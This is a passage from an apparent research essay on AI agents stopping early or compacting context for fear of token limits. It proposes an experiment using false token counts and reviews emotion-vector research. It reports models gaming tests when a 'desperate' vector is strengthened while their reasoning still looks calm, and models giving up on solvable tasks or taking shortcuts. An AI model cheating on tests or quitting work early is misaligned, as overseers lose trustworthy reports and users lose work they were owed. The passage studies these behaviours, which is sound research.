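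Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 5.5 probably knew how much of their budgets remained. Their early compaction could reflect a cautious policy or a trained habit of saving tokens, and NVIDIA's results don't show which. Opus's habit of answering at the first warning can be explained without a mistaken belief, because the warning was true. GPT-6.1 Sol showed less sign of either behaviour.

Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 gave up on puzzles whose answers would have fitted in the room they had left, so a true lack of room can't explain all their refusals. They may have assumed a lower output limit than they had, expected to make mistakes, or followed a habit of not writing out long lists. The few such failures recorded for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be the judge's mistakes, because they are within its error rate.

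Opus 4.5 is the hardest to place, because better training and the probable lack of a running count would both explain its improvement.

### A test with false counts

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying the true and displayed usage independently. The agent would have a 200,000-token window and a history of either 50,000 or 150,000 tokens. The harness would display a count of 50,000 tokens, a count of 150,000 tokens, or no count. That makes six conditions, two of them with a false count. As the agent works, the harness would add each new token to the displayed count, so a false count would stay wrong by 100,000.

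The task has to be identical in every condition and fit in all of them. Twenty small repairs, each with its own test and taking about 1,500 tokens, would need about 30,000 tokens. A run would count as an early stop if the agent ended it before attempting every repair and running every test. An attempted but incorrect repair would count as an error, so that mistakes caused by context rot are not counted as early stopping.

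As a control, the conditions without a count should include a neutral line, like the placebo sentence that Nabi and colleagues used, wherever the others display a number.

The table gives the expected frequency of early stops under each explanation, assuming that the agent accepts any count it sees. Under the cautious policy, the agent stops when fewer than 60,000 tokens appear to remain. The agent that misjudges the window assumes a limit of 160,000 tokens unless it sees a count, and the agent that misjudges the task expects to need 70,000 tokens instead of 30,000.

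| True usage | Displayed usage | Cautious policy | Misjudged window | Misjudged task | Habit set off by the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | Common | Rare | Common | Rare |
| 50,000 | None | Unclear | Rare | Unclear | Rare |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | Rare | Rare | Rare | Common |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | Common | Rare | Common | Common |
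| 150,000 | None | Unclear | Common | Unclear | Common |

The "unclear" entries depend on how well the agent can judge its usage on its own. If an agent stops early because it misjudges its window, the early stopping disappears once it sees a correct count. But if it keeps assuming the same limit despite the count, its early stops will follow its true usage and look like a habit.

Real models may respond to both the number and the history. Let S(t, d) be the share of runs that stop early with a true usage of t thousand tokens and a displayed usage of d thousand. The average effect of the displayed number is

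D = ½ [S(50, 150) − S(50, 50) + S(150, 150) − S(150, 50)],

and the average effect of the history is

H = ½ [S(150, 50) − S(50, 50) + S(150, 150) − S(50, 150)].

If the four shares S(50, 50), S(50, 150), S(150, 50) and S(150, 150) were 10%, 40%, 15% and 45%, D would be 30 points and H would be 5, so the number would matter far more than the history. With about 80 runs per condition, or 480 in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in early stopping from 20% to 40% between two conditions.

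An agent that insists on a large margin and one that overestimates the remaining work produce the same pattern in the table. To separate them, the researchers could tell some agents that the remaining repairs need about 30,000 tokens. This should keep an agent that overestimates the work from stopping early, but not one that insists on a large margin. The researchers could also leave only one repair to do and check whether the agent still stops, which would suggest a habit of stopping when the token count is low.

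Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of late-stage cues by using two versions of the long history, one containing 100,000 tokens of neutral documentation and the other a record of finished repairs. Halfway through each run, they could also copy the session and ask the copy how many tokens remain and how many the work still needs. Answering these questions in the original session would use tokens and could affect the result. Lin and colleagues collected estimates from replayed sessions for a similar reason.

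Sonnet 4.5 would be the most informative model to test, but only Anthropic could switch off its true counts. Other researchers could show imitation token-count notices to Opus 5.5 or an open model such as Kimi K3. They would first have to check that the model uses these notices, for example by telling it to compact its context when the displayed count reaches a certain figure.

### What the word "anxiety" adds

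An anxious person acts more on a feared outcome than on the actual situation. The word fits Sonnet 4.5 in Devin in this respect, because the model seemed to react to an expected shortage of context rather than a real one. It fits early compaction less well, since that may simply be a way to save context. "Anxiety" also suggests a feeling, and none of the studies that use the word measured feelings.

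Anthropic's research on emotion concepts does report internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 when tokens run low. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's internal activity over one emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting pattern is called an emotion vector, and they could measure its strength at every token of any other text.

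In one Claude Code session, the vector for "desperate" became active at the words "We're at 501k tokens", while the vector for "happy" weakened. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model associates token limits with negative reactions. The reported example doesn't cover the vector for "nervous", which is most closely linked to the word "anxiety".

The model kept working on its tasks, so the internal pattern was active without the behaviour that Cognition called context anxiety. One session can't show how often this happens, especially since the researchers chose their short examples from transcripts where the vectors were strongly active.

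The vectors can influence what the model does. The researchers varied the strength of the "desperate" vector in coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% at the weakest setting to about 70% at the strongest. Cheating to pass a test somewhat resembles Devin's shortcuts, but the researchers didn't examine whether the vector makes a model stop early or skip work to save tokens.

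The tone of a transcript is not a reliable sign of these internal patterns. Anthropic found that strengthening a model's "desperate" vector could make it cheat more while its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. An agent that writes an orderly closing summary may therefore have the same internal activity as one that complains about its budget. A complaint alone also doesn't prove that these patterns caused an agent to stop early.

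The research also gives little support to the idea that a mood builds up as the context window fills. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of characters in a story. Anthropic found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the network's activity, though the model can recover information about emotions from earlier text. Anthropic also stresses that the vectors don't imply subjective experience.

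One of the paper's methods could test the effect of displayed token counts. The researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller a user had taken, and the "afraid" vector grew stronger as the dose became dangerous. They could similarly change only the token count shown in a fixed coding session. If the "desperate" vector rose with the displayed usage, the number alone would be enough to activate it. Weakening the vector in sessions with a low count would then test whether it contributes to early stopping.
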